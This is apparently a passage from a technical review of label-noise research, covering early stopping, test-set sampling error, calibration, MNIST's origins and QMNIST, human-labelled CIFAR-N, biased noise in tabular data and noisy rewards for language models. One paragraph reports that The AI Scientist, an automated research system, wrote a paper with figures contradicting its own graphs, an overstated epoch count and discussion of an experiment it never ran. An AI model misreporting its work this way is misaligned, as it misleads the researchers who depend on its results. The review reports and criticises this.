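William Toner and Amos Storkey tested this in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*. Their method holds out part of the noisy training data and measures the network's accuracy on it after every epoch. If accuracy has not improved for ten epochs, training stops and the program restores the best network so far. The table shows clean test accuracy on MNIST, averaged over three runs. They replaced 80% of the labels with random draws from all ten classes, so about 72% were wrong.

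| Loss | No early stopping | Stopped by noisy labels | Stopped by clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 34.2% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Squared error | 52.4% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| GCE | 66.6% | 92.4% | 92.6% |
| SCE | 32.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Forward correction | 86.8% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Backward correction | 77.2% | 88.5% | 89.9% |

Noisy validation labels worked almost as well as clean ones for early stopping. Early stopping also cut the gap between the best and worst loss functions from 55 points to four. GCE trailed forward correction by 20 points at the end of training but matched it when both stopped early, even though forward correction had the true transition matrix. A comparison without early stopping therefore mostly measures how well each loss function resists memorization over a long training run.

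Noisy labels can be used to identify the best epoch because symmetric noise below the threshold shrinks the gaps in accuracy between classifiers without changing their order. In a run with 36% noise on MNIST, Toner and Storkey found that the relation between noisy and clean accuracy almost exactly followed the straight line expected from theory.

The smaller gaps are harder to measure. At a true noise rate of 72% with ten classes, a gain of one point on clean labels raises accuracy on noisy labels by only 0.2 points. For a network that is about 90% accurate, estimating clean accuracy from 10,000 noisy validation labels gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with about 7 points from 1,000 labels. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that even a small noisy validation set is reliable for choosing a model, but how small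 it can be depends heavily on the noise rate. Comparing epochs on the same images helps because they share much of the random error.

### When noisy validation labels mislead

Toner and Storkey prove that symmetric noise, at the same rate for every image and below the threshold, is the only kind under which the classifier with the highest accuracy on noisy labels is always the best one, whatever the data and the candidates. Suppose that every image's recorded label is correct with probability 0.6, a common wrong class with probability 0.35 and a rare wrong class with probability 0.05. Two classifiers are each right on 60% of images. If the first always errs towards the common wrong class, its accuracy on noisy labels is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.35, or 50%. If the second always errs towards the rare one, its accuracy is 38%. The first would still score higher on noisy labels if its true accuracy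 were several points lower.

This happened with decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions. On an artificial three-class dataset with about 40% of labels shifted to the next class, the tree depth with the best noisy accuracy gave a clean accuracy 18 points below the best available. A neural network trained on the same data didn't have this problem because its noisy and clean accuracies peaked at almost the same epoch.

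The worst-case guarantee for networks is weak. If 40% of each class's labels move to one other class and noisy accuracy peaks at 50%, the chosen network could be up to 33 points worse than the best one. In practice, it was usually within one point of the best, probably because a network's different kinds of mistake fall and then rise together during training. On MNIST images of 0, 1 and 2 with class-dependent noise, the two kinds of mistake reached their minimums one epoch apart.

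Using noisy labels to decide when to stop training no longer works once a wrong label becomes more common than the correct one. In a sweep over class-dependent noise on MNIST, stopping by noisy labels gave the same accuracy as stopping by clean labels up to that threshold, but the two accuracies diverged immediately beyond it.

Classifiers trained on photographs also provide a counterexample. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021), a Co-teaching classifier with 69.9% accuracy on clean labels scored only 45.9% on a noisy validation set, less than another classifier trained on the same data. According to the paper, ranking classifiers by their accuracy on noisy validation labels can lead to the wrong choice of model.

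### The EMNIST test

Toner and Storkey also compared the three stopping rules on EMNIST, where a linear classifier with 28% accuracy supplied the wrong labels.

| Loss | No early stopping | Stopped by noisy labels | Stopped by clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.5% | 91.6% | 92.4% |
| Squared error | 76.3% | 53.9% | 75.1% |
| GCE | 15.1% | 11.9% | 14.4% |
| SCE | 86.6% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
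| Forward correction | 71.0% | 68.3% | 70.9% |
| Backward correction | 89.2% | 89.9% | 90.8% |

Cross-entropy barely benefited from early stopping, even with clean labels, so memorization did little harm here. This test therefore provides little evidence about whether noisy labels can prevent memorization on EMNIST. The paper does not report the noise rate or which of the six EMNIST datasets it used, so the result is hard to compare with others.

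GCE, one of the best losses on MNIST, failed under all three rules. This could be because it learns slowly at first when there are many classes, and the same problem may have affected squared error. Squared error averaged 53.9% over three runs with a standard deviation of 27.9 points, which would be consistent with two runs near 74% and one near 14%. Training in the failed run may have stopped after ten epochs without visible improvement, while the network was still learning slowly. A longer waiting period would reduce this risk.

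Waiting longer to stop training can help in other cases too. On CIFAR-10 with class-dependent noise, forward correction scored 89.6% without early stopping, 84.6% with early stopping based on noisy labels and 85.4% with early stopping based on clean labels. Clean labels gave nearly the same result as noisy ones, so the stopping rule itself caused the drop. Toner and Storkey note that accuracy on clean data can fall and then rise again later in training, sometimes to a higher peak when the noise rate is about 5%.

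### Tuning on clean data

Choosing an algorithm's settings on clean data gives it information about the noise. For example, the best value of GCE's setting q depends on how many labels are wrong, so picking q by clean accuracy at every noise rate in effect tunes the algorithm to that rate. In practice, nobody would have that information without a set of trusted labels, which could also be used for training.

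*When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) compared the two approaches and found that most methods were more accurate when clean validation labels were used for both tuning and early stopping. Its main conclusions were the same with both approaches.

A validation set with noisy labels is often enough for tuning. In Jana and Ghosh's MNIST experiments at η = 0.5, raising q from 0.5 to 0.7 increased GCE's accuracy by 22 points. Measured on labels with the same symmetric noise, the gain would be about 10 points, which a validation set of a few thousand images would easily detect.

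Rolnick and colleagues chose the best of four learning rates separately at each noise level and do not mention a validation set. If they chose by test accuracy, the bias is probably small. Picking the best of four equally good networks would raise a measured accuracy of 91% by about 0.3 points through chance in the test sample.

Retuning has a larger effect on what the curve means. The best learning rate fell as noise rose, so using a single rate for all levels would probably have made the curve steeper. The retuned curve shows how much noise a network can tolerate when it is adjusted for each noise level. Zhu and colleagues kept their settings fixed, so their curve shows the effect of worsening labels without retuning.

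### How small a gap the test set can show

A network that classifies 98% of MNIST's 10,000 test images correctly makes 200 errors. On another 10,000 digits from the same source, the number of errors would typically differ from its expected value by about 14, and 95% of the time by at most about 27. Sampling error alone is therefore about ±0.3 percentage points in the accuracy.

Published comparisons sometimes rely on much smaller gaps. Zhou and colleagues write that their AUL loss beats SCE and three other losses on MNIST under class-dependent noise with rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.1, AUL scored 99.15% and SCE 99.14%, a difference of one image in 10,000. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.09 and 0.04 points, so the standard error of the difference from run-to-run variation alone is about 0.06 points, six times the gap. At 0.3, AUL led by more than five points, which is large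 enough to support the claim at that rate.

Repeated runs measure run-to-run variation, but three runs give only a rough estimate of it. A 95% confidence interval for the mean of three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way, compared with 0.7 for ten runs. Repeating runs does not remove the test set's sampling error, because every run is tested on the same 10,000 images.

Paired comparisons reduce that error by looking only at the images on which two networks disagree. Suppose network A makes 180 errors and network B makes 200, and 140 of the misclassified images are the same. Then only B is wrong on 60 images, and only A is wrong on 40. Treated as independent samples, the two accuracies differ by 0.2 points with a standard error of about 0.2, which is no evidence of a real difference. The paired comparison has a standard error of only 0.1. If the networks were equally good,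 a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur about 6% of the time.

Experimenters can also pair training runs by training every method on the same sets of wrong labels. An unusually harmful set then affects all the methods, and the experimenters can take the differences between methods on each set and average them. This requires a record of the random seeds but no extra training.

### Ceiling effects and EMNIST's harder classes

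Zhou and colleagues tested ten losses on MNIST with clean labels, and accuracy ranged from 98.6% to 99.4%. On CIFAR-10, the same losses ranged from 75.7% to 91.6%. MNIST leaves so little room for improvement that methods look alike until the noise is heavy, and a few wrong test labels can change a score by as much as the differences between methods.

EMNIST leaves more room for improvement than MNIST. The table uses round numbers for illustration and shows how much a method's accuracy would rise if it made a tenth fewer errors.

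| Test set | Images | Accuracy | Sampling error (95%) | Gain from removing a tenth of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 99% | ±0.20 points | 0.10 points |
| EMNIST Digits | 40,000 | 99% | ±0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| EMNIST Letters | 20,800 | 93% | ±0.35 points | 0.70 points |
| EMNIST Balanced | 18,800 | 85% | ±0.51 points | 1.50 points |

On MNIST, the improvement would be half the sampling error, while on Balanced it would be about three times the sampling error. Digits is as easy as MNIST, but its test set is four times as large, which halves the sampling error. Some of the errors on Letters and Balanced can't be eliminated, because no method can reliably tell an I from an L when they are written identically.

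### Coverage and outlier rejection

Accuracy measures how often a classifier correctly labels images from known classes, regardless of how certain it is of each answer. A classifier in use may also need to recognize images that belong to none of its classes, and label noise can harm this ability without lowering other scores.

Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025), in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, tested BCOPS, a method that gives each image a set of possible classes. A class enters the set if the image is similar enough to that class's training examples. If no class qualifies, BCOPS rejects the image as an outlier. Coverage is the share of images whose true class is in the set, and the target was 95%.

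BCOPS was trained on 36,017 MNIST images of the digits 0 to 5 and tested on all ten digits, so it should have rejected every 6, 7, 8 and 9. As random label errors increased, its average coverage almost never fell below 95% and even rose slightly. But the share of outliers it rejected dropped sharply within the first 10% of noise, then recovered as the noise increased further.

The sets may have come to include most or all of the classes. A set that lists all six digits always contains the right one, so its coverage is perfect, but it gives the user no information and never rejects a 7. The average set size would show whether this happened. The later recovery may not mean that the method was working again. When labels are completely random, every class is the same mixture of six digits, and the method may still reject a 7 because it resembles none of them.

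The exact noise rates are uncertain. The paper's formula redraws labels from all classes, including the true one, so 10% noise would mean 8.3% wrong labels with six classes. However, the authors attribute a symmetrical curve on two-class data to labels becoming inverted at high noise, which would happen only if the redraw excluded the true class. The difference is too small to affect the main finding.

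Early stopping may not protect outlier detection as well as it protects accuracy. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) found that, for the same loss of accuracy from label noise, detection could deteriorate more in networks whose training was stopped early. Experimenters who care about outliers should therefore check detection as well as accuracy when choosing the epoch at which to stop.

### Calibration

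A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

Label noise can raise ECE by making a network either underconfident or overconfident. At η = 0.4 on MNIST, a network that has learned the frequencies of the noisy labels gives the correct digit a probability of about 0.6 but is right about 98% of the time, so it is underconfident by about 0.38. A network that has memorized its labels may give every answer a probability close to 1 but be right only 74% of the time, so it is overconfident by about 0.26. ECE alone does not distinguish these cases, so a sweep should also report average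 confidence minus accuracy.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) built The AI Scientist, an AI system that thinks of research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reproduces a paper the system wrote on label noise and calibration, with their comments in the margin. The system trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 at noise rates from 10% to 50%. On MNIST, it reported that accuracy stayed above 90% at higher noise rates while ECE increased under class-dependent noise.

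The team agreed with this finding for class-dependent noise but marked serious errors elsewhere. For CIFAR-10, the text gives an accuracy of about 85% without noise, but the paper's graph shows 75%. The text also gives an ECE as high as 0.35, where the graph shows 0.23 or 0.24. The paper describes 100 epochs of training, but the code ran 20 or 30. It also discusses the effect of temperature scaling, a common way to correct a network's confidence, although the system never ran that experiment. Yamada and colleagues reprint two workshop reviews, both of which recommended rejection, but the team found the wrong numbers through its own check.

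The MNIST result is still plausible, partly because the team tested the ECE code against a standard library and the two agreed once both received probabilities. The claim that noise makes networks overconfident has less support, because the paper omits the graphs of confidence against accuracy that would show the direction of the error. The accuracy claim probably does not extend to 50% noise. The code changed each corrupted label to the next digit, so at that rate each digit's images would have the wrong label as often as the right one.

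### What a sweep should report

Other researchers can compare a sweep with their own if it reports:

- the dataset version, the number of classes and the size of each split;
- the noise recipe, the true noise rate and the random seeds;
- the network, optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of epochs;
- accuracy at the final epoch and at the epoch chosen by noisy validation labels;
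- the settings tried at each noise level, and whether clean or noisy labels decided between them;
- the result of every run, including failed ones, and each network's predictions on the test images;
- average confidence alongside accuracy, and set size alongside coverage if the method outputs sets.

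## Real labelling errors, new writers and larger models

Errors in ordinary datasets come from hurried annotators, faulty software and search engines, and nobody chooses their rate or pattern as an experimenter does in a noise sweep. Even with correct training data, a classifier can make mistakes if its users write differently from the people who supplied that data. Such a mismatch led to MNIST's present form.

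### Census workers and high-school students

In 1992, NIST and the US Census Bureau held a competition to test how well machines could read hand-printed characters. Each team received a labelled training set and, later, an unlabelled test set. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports that 26 organizations returned results. The training characters came from 2,100 Census Bureau field workers, and the test characters came from 500 high-school students, who filled in the forms as a short class exercise.

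Many teams had error rates below 1% on digits they held out from the training set. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, reports that their results were "much worse" on the test set, which contained digits written by students. Error rates on these digits ranged from 1.6% to 20.7%, and about half of the systems stayed below 5%. A person who classified 10,000 of them, at about two per second, got 1.57% wrong. A typical system therefore made most of its errors on digits that people can read.

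The competition alone could not explain the drop, because the teams used different classifiers and some trained on their own data. Patrick Grother of NIST therefore ran a small follow-up study with a single classifier. It compares each new digit with the training digits and gives the closest ones the most weight. Grother took 500 writers from each group, trained on 450 and tested on 50 others, and repeated the test for ten sets of 50. The table shows the average error rates.

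| Training digits | Tested on census workers | Tested on students |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

When the training digits come from census workers, the error rate is four times as high on students' digits as on census workers' digits, an increase of 5.1 percentage points. Training on students' digits instead removes 3.0 of those points, so the mismatch between the groups accounts for a little more than half of the increase. The other 2.1 points remain even when the training and test writers come from the same group, so they reflect how much harder the students' digits are.

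Wilkinson and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The census workers returned their forms voluntarily, while the students were required to. The program that cut the census workers' forms into single characters also failed more often, and it may have discarded the most difficult characters. Some shapes were also rare in the training set. Students wrote the European crossed 7 far more often than census workers did, and when Kodak's team added crossed 7s to its training data, its error rate fell from 4.7% to 4.1%.

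Accuracy fell as much as it does under very heavy label noise, although no labels were wrong and no images were damaged. The convolutional networks that Zhu and colleagues trained on MNIST lost five points of accuracy only when somewhere between 70% and 80% of the training labels were wrong. The comparison is rough because the classifiers differ, but few real datasets contain that many errors, and a change of users is common.

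### What the mixing removed

MNIST's makers responded by redistributing the writers between the training and test sets, as *Comparison of classifier methods* (Bottou, Cortes and colleagues, 1994) describes. They put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, with nearly 30,000 digits in each. They then added census workers' digits until each set had 60,000, and later kept only 10,000 of the test digits.

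LeCun and colleagues did this because they adjusted the size of their classifiers to the amount and complexity of the training data, and the theory behind that adjustment assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. They accepted that a real application might involve a mismatch like NIST's, but thought it was prudent and usually possible to guard against one.

AT&T Bell Laboratories, where they worked, had entered four systems in the competition, with error rates between 3.2% and 4.8% on the students' digits. Its convolutional networks had error rates between 0.7% and 1.7% on the mixed data. Better networks explain part of this improvement, but the new test was also easier, since half of its digits came from census workers and the training set now included students' digits.

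MNIST still tests whether a classifier can read the handwriting of people outside the training set, because no student contributed to both sets, but it no longer tests whether the classifier can read a new kind of writer. This limitation applies to every sweep on MNIST. A network that keeps 98% accuracy with 40% wrong labels can learn to read the digits of familiar groups from bad labels, but it might still fail on the handwriting of a third group.

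The original split is easy to restore because Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced every MNIST digit to its writer. Students wrote the even-numbered images among the first 58,100 in the training set, and census workers wrote the rest. In the test set, the first 5,001 images come from students and the other 4,999 from census workers. An experimenter could train on census workers' digits with added label noise, test on students' digits, and see whether label noise and new writers together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

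The same experiment would be useful on letters. NIST's study suggested that the students' letters differed from the census workers' but were not significantly harder to recognise. Special Database 19, the source of EMNIST, contains letters from both groups, so a sweep on them could measure the effect of a mismatch with less interference from differences in difficulty.

Even small differences between training and test images matter. Because of a rounding error in the original program, the average MNIST digit sits half a pixel from the centre of its frame. Yadav and Bottou found that networks trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test set.

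### Fifty thousand unused test digits

Researchers have tested on the same 10,000 MNIST digits for decades, so they may have chosen methods that suit those images by chance. Testing on new digits from the same source would show whether they have. The original test set had 60,000 digits, but only 10,000 were published and the rest were lost.

Yadav and Bottou rebuilt the MNIST images from NIST's original scans. They wrote a program that followed the published description. Then, over several rounds, they matched its output to the known training images, studied the worst matches and corrected the program. In the final version, called QMNIST, every pixel in most training images is within one grey level out of 255 of the original, but 147 images are shifted by a pixel. They then trained a range of classifiers on MNIST and compared error rates on the old and new test digits.

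| Classifier | Published 10,000 | Rebuilt 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (k = 3) | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 (convolutional, 1990s) | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Combination of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every classifier does slightly worse on the new digits, but only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swap places in the ranking, and the differences between them are smaller than the sampling error. Yadav and Bottou conclude that repeated use of the test set has made published error rates a little too low, but that comparisons between methods are still valid.

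The published digits may also be easier. The 4,999 census digits among them come from only 48 people, and Yadav and Bottou describe these digits as very clean. All the classifiers were tested on the same two sets, so an easier published set would lower every error rate in the left-hand column. Comparing the old and new digits separately for students and census workers would help settle this.

The effect is small either way. The largest gap in the table is 0.41 percentage points, less than a tenth of the accuracy Grother's classifier lost when it moved from census workers' handwriting to students'. Yadav and Bottou also consider a shift in the data far more dangerous than overusing a well-matched test set.

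### Wrong labels in MNIST

MNIST's labels are unusually accurate. NIST classified the students' characters with its own recognition system, and people checked every classification. Some errors remain, and researchers have found them by looking for images whose label differs from a trained network's prediction.

Müller and Markert (2019), in *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets*, trained a network on the recorded labels and inspected the images whose labels it gave the lowest probability. They found at least four wrong labels in MNIST. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag 100 of the 10,000 test images as possibly mislabelled. Paid reviewers confirmed 15 errors, or 0.15% of the test set.

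Confident learning sets a separate threshold for each class, because a network may be more certain about some classes than others. Suppose the network gives images labelled 9 an average probability of 0.96 for that digit. This average becomes the threshold for 9. If an image labelled 4 gets a probability of 0.98 for 9, it passes the threshold, so the method counts it as a probable 9 with a wrong label. The network makes these predictions for images it did not train on, so it cannot have memorized their labels.

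Fifteen wrong labels are too few to affect a noise sweep, but they matter when comparing the most accurate models. The combination of three networks in the QMNIST comparison made 24 errors on the published test set. If it classified all the mislabelled images correctly, 15 of those errors would be correct answers.

The digits that LeCun and colleagues used before MNIST had a different kind of error. A program had cut them out of handwritten US postcodes, sometimes adding stray ink or losing part of a digit, which spoiled about 2% of the test set. A vertical fragment of a 7, for instance, looked like a 1 with the wrong label. A single bad cut like this caused both sample corruption and label noise, which sweeps treat as separate problems.

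### Whether searches for wrong labels carry over

A method that finds random errors may miss human ones, because people tend to mislabel images that are hard for a network too. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared methods for finding wrong labels on twelve image and tabular datasets, some with artificial errors and some with real ones. Each method could flag a share of examples equal to the noise rate, and was scored by the share of wrong labels it missed. For the 15 errors in the MNIST test set, for example, a method would flag 15 images, and if nine of them were mislabelled, it would have missed six of the 15 errors, or 40%.

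They describe most methods by three choices:

- whether the network trains on the example that it judges;
- how to measure disagreement between the network's output and the label;
- how to combine the measurements from different epochs.

The small-loss rule in Co-teaching, for example, judges examples that the network trains on, measures disagreement by cross-entropy and uses only the latest epoch.

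No combination was best in every setting. The results depended on the type of noise, the number of classes, the network and the length of training. But one new combination was near the top in every setting. It averages the network's probabilities over all epochs, then compares the average for the recorded label with the highest average among the other labels.

Suppose an image of a 9 has the label 4. Early in training the network classifies it as a 9, but by the last epoch it has memorized the label and gives 4 a probability of 0.99. A method that uses only the last epoch misses the error. A method that averages the probabilities over all epochs can still detect it, because the averages might be 0.60 for 9 and 0.35 for 4. Averaging relies on networks learning common patterns before they memorize individual labels, as they do on MNIST with random errors. The method's good results on real errors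 suggest that networks often learn in the same order there.

Pickler and colleagues also found that training separate networks, so that no network scores examples it was trained on, brought no consistent benefit except with confident learning. This matters because the usual procedure trains several networks instead of one, which takes more computation.

### Labels from the web

In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran the first large test of whether findings from synthetic noise apply to web data. They replaced correctly labelled photographs with wrongly labelled ones from web searches, at controlled rates of up to 80%, and compared the effect with that of random label changes at the same rates.

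Labelling errors from web searches did less damage than random label changes. A likely reason is that a bad search result often shows something outside the dataset's classes or related to the search term, while a random change puts a wrong label on a typical image of another class. Rolnick and colleagues' experiments with randomly labelled photographs of objects outside the dataset's classes are consistent with this explanation.

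Jiang and colleagues found that defences that did well against synthetic noise helped less when the errors came from the web. Networks did not always learn the correct patterns first on this data, so early stopping was less reliable. The synthetic tests had therefore overstated both the damage from wrong labels and the value of the remedies. These results are from 2020, and the networks started either from random weights or from weights trained on ImageNet. Later researchers have had much better image features to build on.

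### Labels from paid annotators

CIFAR-N, which Wei, Zhu and colleagues released in 2022, gives the CIFAR photographs new labels from paid annotators. Three people labelled each CIFAR-10 training image. Researchers can use the majority label, which is wrong for about 9% of images, or one person's label, which is wrong for about 17–18%. The "Worst" version uses a wrong label whenever any of the three people made a mistake, so 40.2% of its labels are wrong.

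Zhu and colleagues also trained their linear classifier on DINOv2 features with these labels, again without correcting for errors. The table compares its accuracy with that of two methods designed for noisy labels.

| Training labels | Noise rate | DivideMix | ProMix | Linear classifier on DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three | about 9% | 95.0% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, one annotator | about 17% | 95.2% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
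| CIFAR-10, Worst | 40.2% | 92.6% | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100, one annotator | about 40% | 71.1% | 73.8% | 83.2% |

The linear classifier beats the other two methods on every set of labels except Worst. The comparison favours it because it uses features from DINOv2, which had already been trained on a huge collection of other photographs, while the other two methods had no such pretraining. The result is good evidence that strong features can replace elaborate defences against label errors, but it does not show that ignoring the noise would work as well for a network that has to learn its features from the noisy data.

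With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the same kind of classifier scored 99.1%. With 40.2% human errors it scored 95.7%, so its error rate was almost five times as high. At 17%, human errors barely reduced its accuracy. Random noise therefore approximated the effect of human errors well at moderate rates but understated it at a high rate.

Relative signal strength may explain this. Unlike symmetric noise, human errors cluster, so the most common label for some images is wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimated that this happens for at most 4% of images with the Worst labels, close to the 3.4 points of accuracy that the classifier lost. The two figures agree partly because the estimate came from comparing linear classifiers trained on clean and noisy labels. Even so, it means that when about 40% of the labels are wrong, they mislead the classifier on only a few per cent of images.

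Human errors also appear to reduce accuracy much less than some artificial errors that depend on the image. DivideMix reached 92.6% with the Worst labels, but only 45.2% in one CILN test on CIFAR-10 at a noise rate of 47.3%. ProMix reached 96.3% with the Worst labels, compared with 66.3% on MNIST under BadLabel at a noise rate of 40%. Differences in data and training account for some of these gaps. Still, a method's failure on deliberately difficult noise is weak evidence that it will fail on ordinary human errors.

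Chen and colleagues report possible gains from Rockafellian relaxation with both synthetic and human labelling errors. The benefit of this method, at least, seems to carry over to human errors, although its size may differ.

### Random and one-sided errors in tables of data

Many practical classifiers use tables of data about people, in which errors can vary with income, age or race. Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025), in *Fault Lines*, tested 22 models on 15 such datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a person has high blood pressure. They added all the noise themselves, so this is another synthetic test, but they modelled one type of noise on known biases in data collection.

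Random noise meant flipping labels regardless of who the person was. The table shows average accuracy and AUC for five of the models. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It is given here as a percentage, so guessing scores 50.

| Model | Accuracy, no added noise | Accuracy, 30–40% noise | AUC, no added noise | AUC, 30–40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
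| Robust-GBDT (decision trees) | 85.4% | 84.3% | 83.0 | 79.0 |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 85.1% | 83.6% | 84.0 | 78.8 |
| FT-Transformer | 85.1% | 84.0% | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| ResNet | 83.8% | 82.0% | 81.0 | 76.9 |
| Support vector machine | 83.4% | 78.1% | 78.3 | 71.8 |

Jackson and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy for the leading models up to 40% noise, and a clear drop at 50%. This matches the theoretical threshold of 50% for two classes. But the accuracy figures overstate how robust the models are, because in several datasets one answer is far more common than the other, and a model can score well by giving that answer in almost every case. AUC, which isn't inflated in this way, fell by four to six points for every model in the table except FT-Transformer. MNIST's classes are nearly equal in size, so accuracy is much less misleading there.

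Jackson and colleagues created what they call biased noise by choosing one group in each dataset, such as people in poverty, and changing 30% of its labels, mostly in one direction. They calculated that this corrupted only about 7% of all labels on average. The true rate may be lower, because they used the size of the whole group, while in some datasets only the labels of one class within the group could change.

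This small amount of noise reduced ResNet's AUC by 4.4% on average, about as much as random noise at 30–40%. An example with two people shows how it can have such a large effect. Suppose a person in poverty has a 60% chance of high blood pressure. If 30% of the positive labels in that group become negative, the recorded chance is 42%, and the best guess changes from yes to no. The model will also rank this person below someone outside the group whose chance is 45%. Random noise at 30% would change the two chances to 54% and 48%, leaving the guess and the order the same.

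Flipping 30% of one class's labels to the other changes the best guess only for cases whose true chance of belonging to the first class is between 50% and 71%. Medical and social data contain many such cases, but MNIST has hardly any because nearly every digit clearly belongs to one class. Relabelling 30% of 4s as 9s should therefore do little harm on MNIST, while similar noise should do much more in a table of medical records. This is a reason to distrust MNIST as a guide to the effect of one-sided errors on uncertain data.

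Jackson and colleagues also report that tree-based models were more dependable under random noise, but that under biased noise FT-Transformer had a higher best AUC than the tree-based XGBoost on 10 of 13 datasets, and its average loss was a third smaller. That average leaves out two datasets, and FT-Transformer's results varied much more with its settings. The table above also weakens the contrast, since FT-Transformer already had the highest AUC of the five models under heavy random noise.

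The damage from noise may not show up at all in a sweep that reports only average accuracy. On a dataset about unemployment, accuracy stayed near 97% under biased noise, but for logistic regression the gap between racial groups in the share of unemployed people the model identified reached 79 percentage points.

### Noisy rewards for language models

Language models often learn from rewards instead of labels. In one common method, a model answers mathematics questions, a program rewards answers whose final result is correct, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of these rewards while training Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Its accuracy on mathematics tasks rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when all the rewards were correct.

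As with wrong labels in a two-class problem, 40% noise leaves correct answers with a fifth of their advantage, so averaging over many answers still recovers it. The result agrees with the MNIST sweeps in this respect.

An experiment in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) complicates that interpretation. They trained a version of the same model built for mathematics, using rewards that were uninformative or systematically wrong, and measured how much it improved on a set of 500 problems.

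| Reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| For correct answers | 29.1 points |
| For matching a wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| At random | 21.4 points |

A network trained on MNIST with uninformative labels performs at chance, but here random rewards produced almost three quarters of the full gain. The model must already have had most of the ability, and training made it use a helpful style more often. For instance, the share of its answers that used computer code for reasoning rose from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards did not bring similar gains for models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

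High accuracy after training on noisy rewards is therefore not enough to show that a language model learned from the correct ones. A sweep needs to include the noise level at which the reward carries no information about the answer, as MNIST sweeps do when they extend to 90% noise. Only accuracy above what the model reaches at that level can be attributed to the information in the reward.

### The case for small benchmarks

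Grother's study is a good argument for small experiments. The competition's 118 sets of results, from dozens of systems, showed that error rates were high but not why. Grother needed only one simple classifier and 1,000 writers to separate the difficulty of the students' digits from the mismatch between the groups, because nothing changed except the training and test writers.

Experimenters can rarely change one property of real label noise without changing the others. CIFAR-10N offers a few fixed noise rates, and the pattern of errors changes with the rate because its Worst labels were chosen to favour mistakes. Jackson and colleagues added errors to medical and social records that already contained an unknown number. On MNIST, the experimenter starts with about 15 known errors in 10,000 test labels and can change the rate, the pattern or the network separately. MNIST networks also take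 little compute to train, so experiments can be repeated many times. Tahmassebpur and colleagues used 100 networks per noise level, which would be infeasible for a language model with billions of parameters.

Controlled tests leave out any variation the experimenter did not think to include. LeCun and colleagues learned this before MNIST existed. Their first database held 1,200 digits from 12 cooperative friends, who wrote each digit neatly in a box. After several groups quickly passed 99% accuracy, the team decided the data were too easy and asked the US Postal Service for real envelopes.
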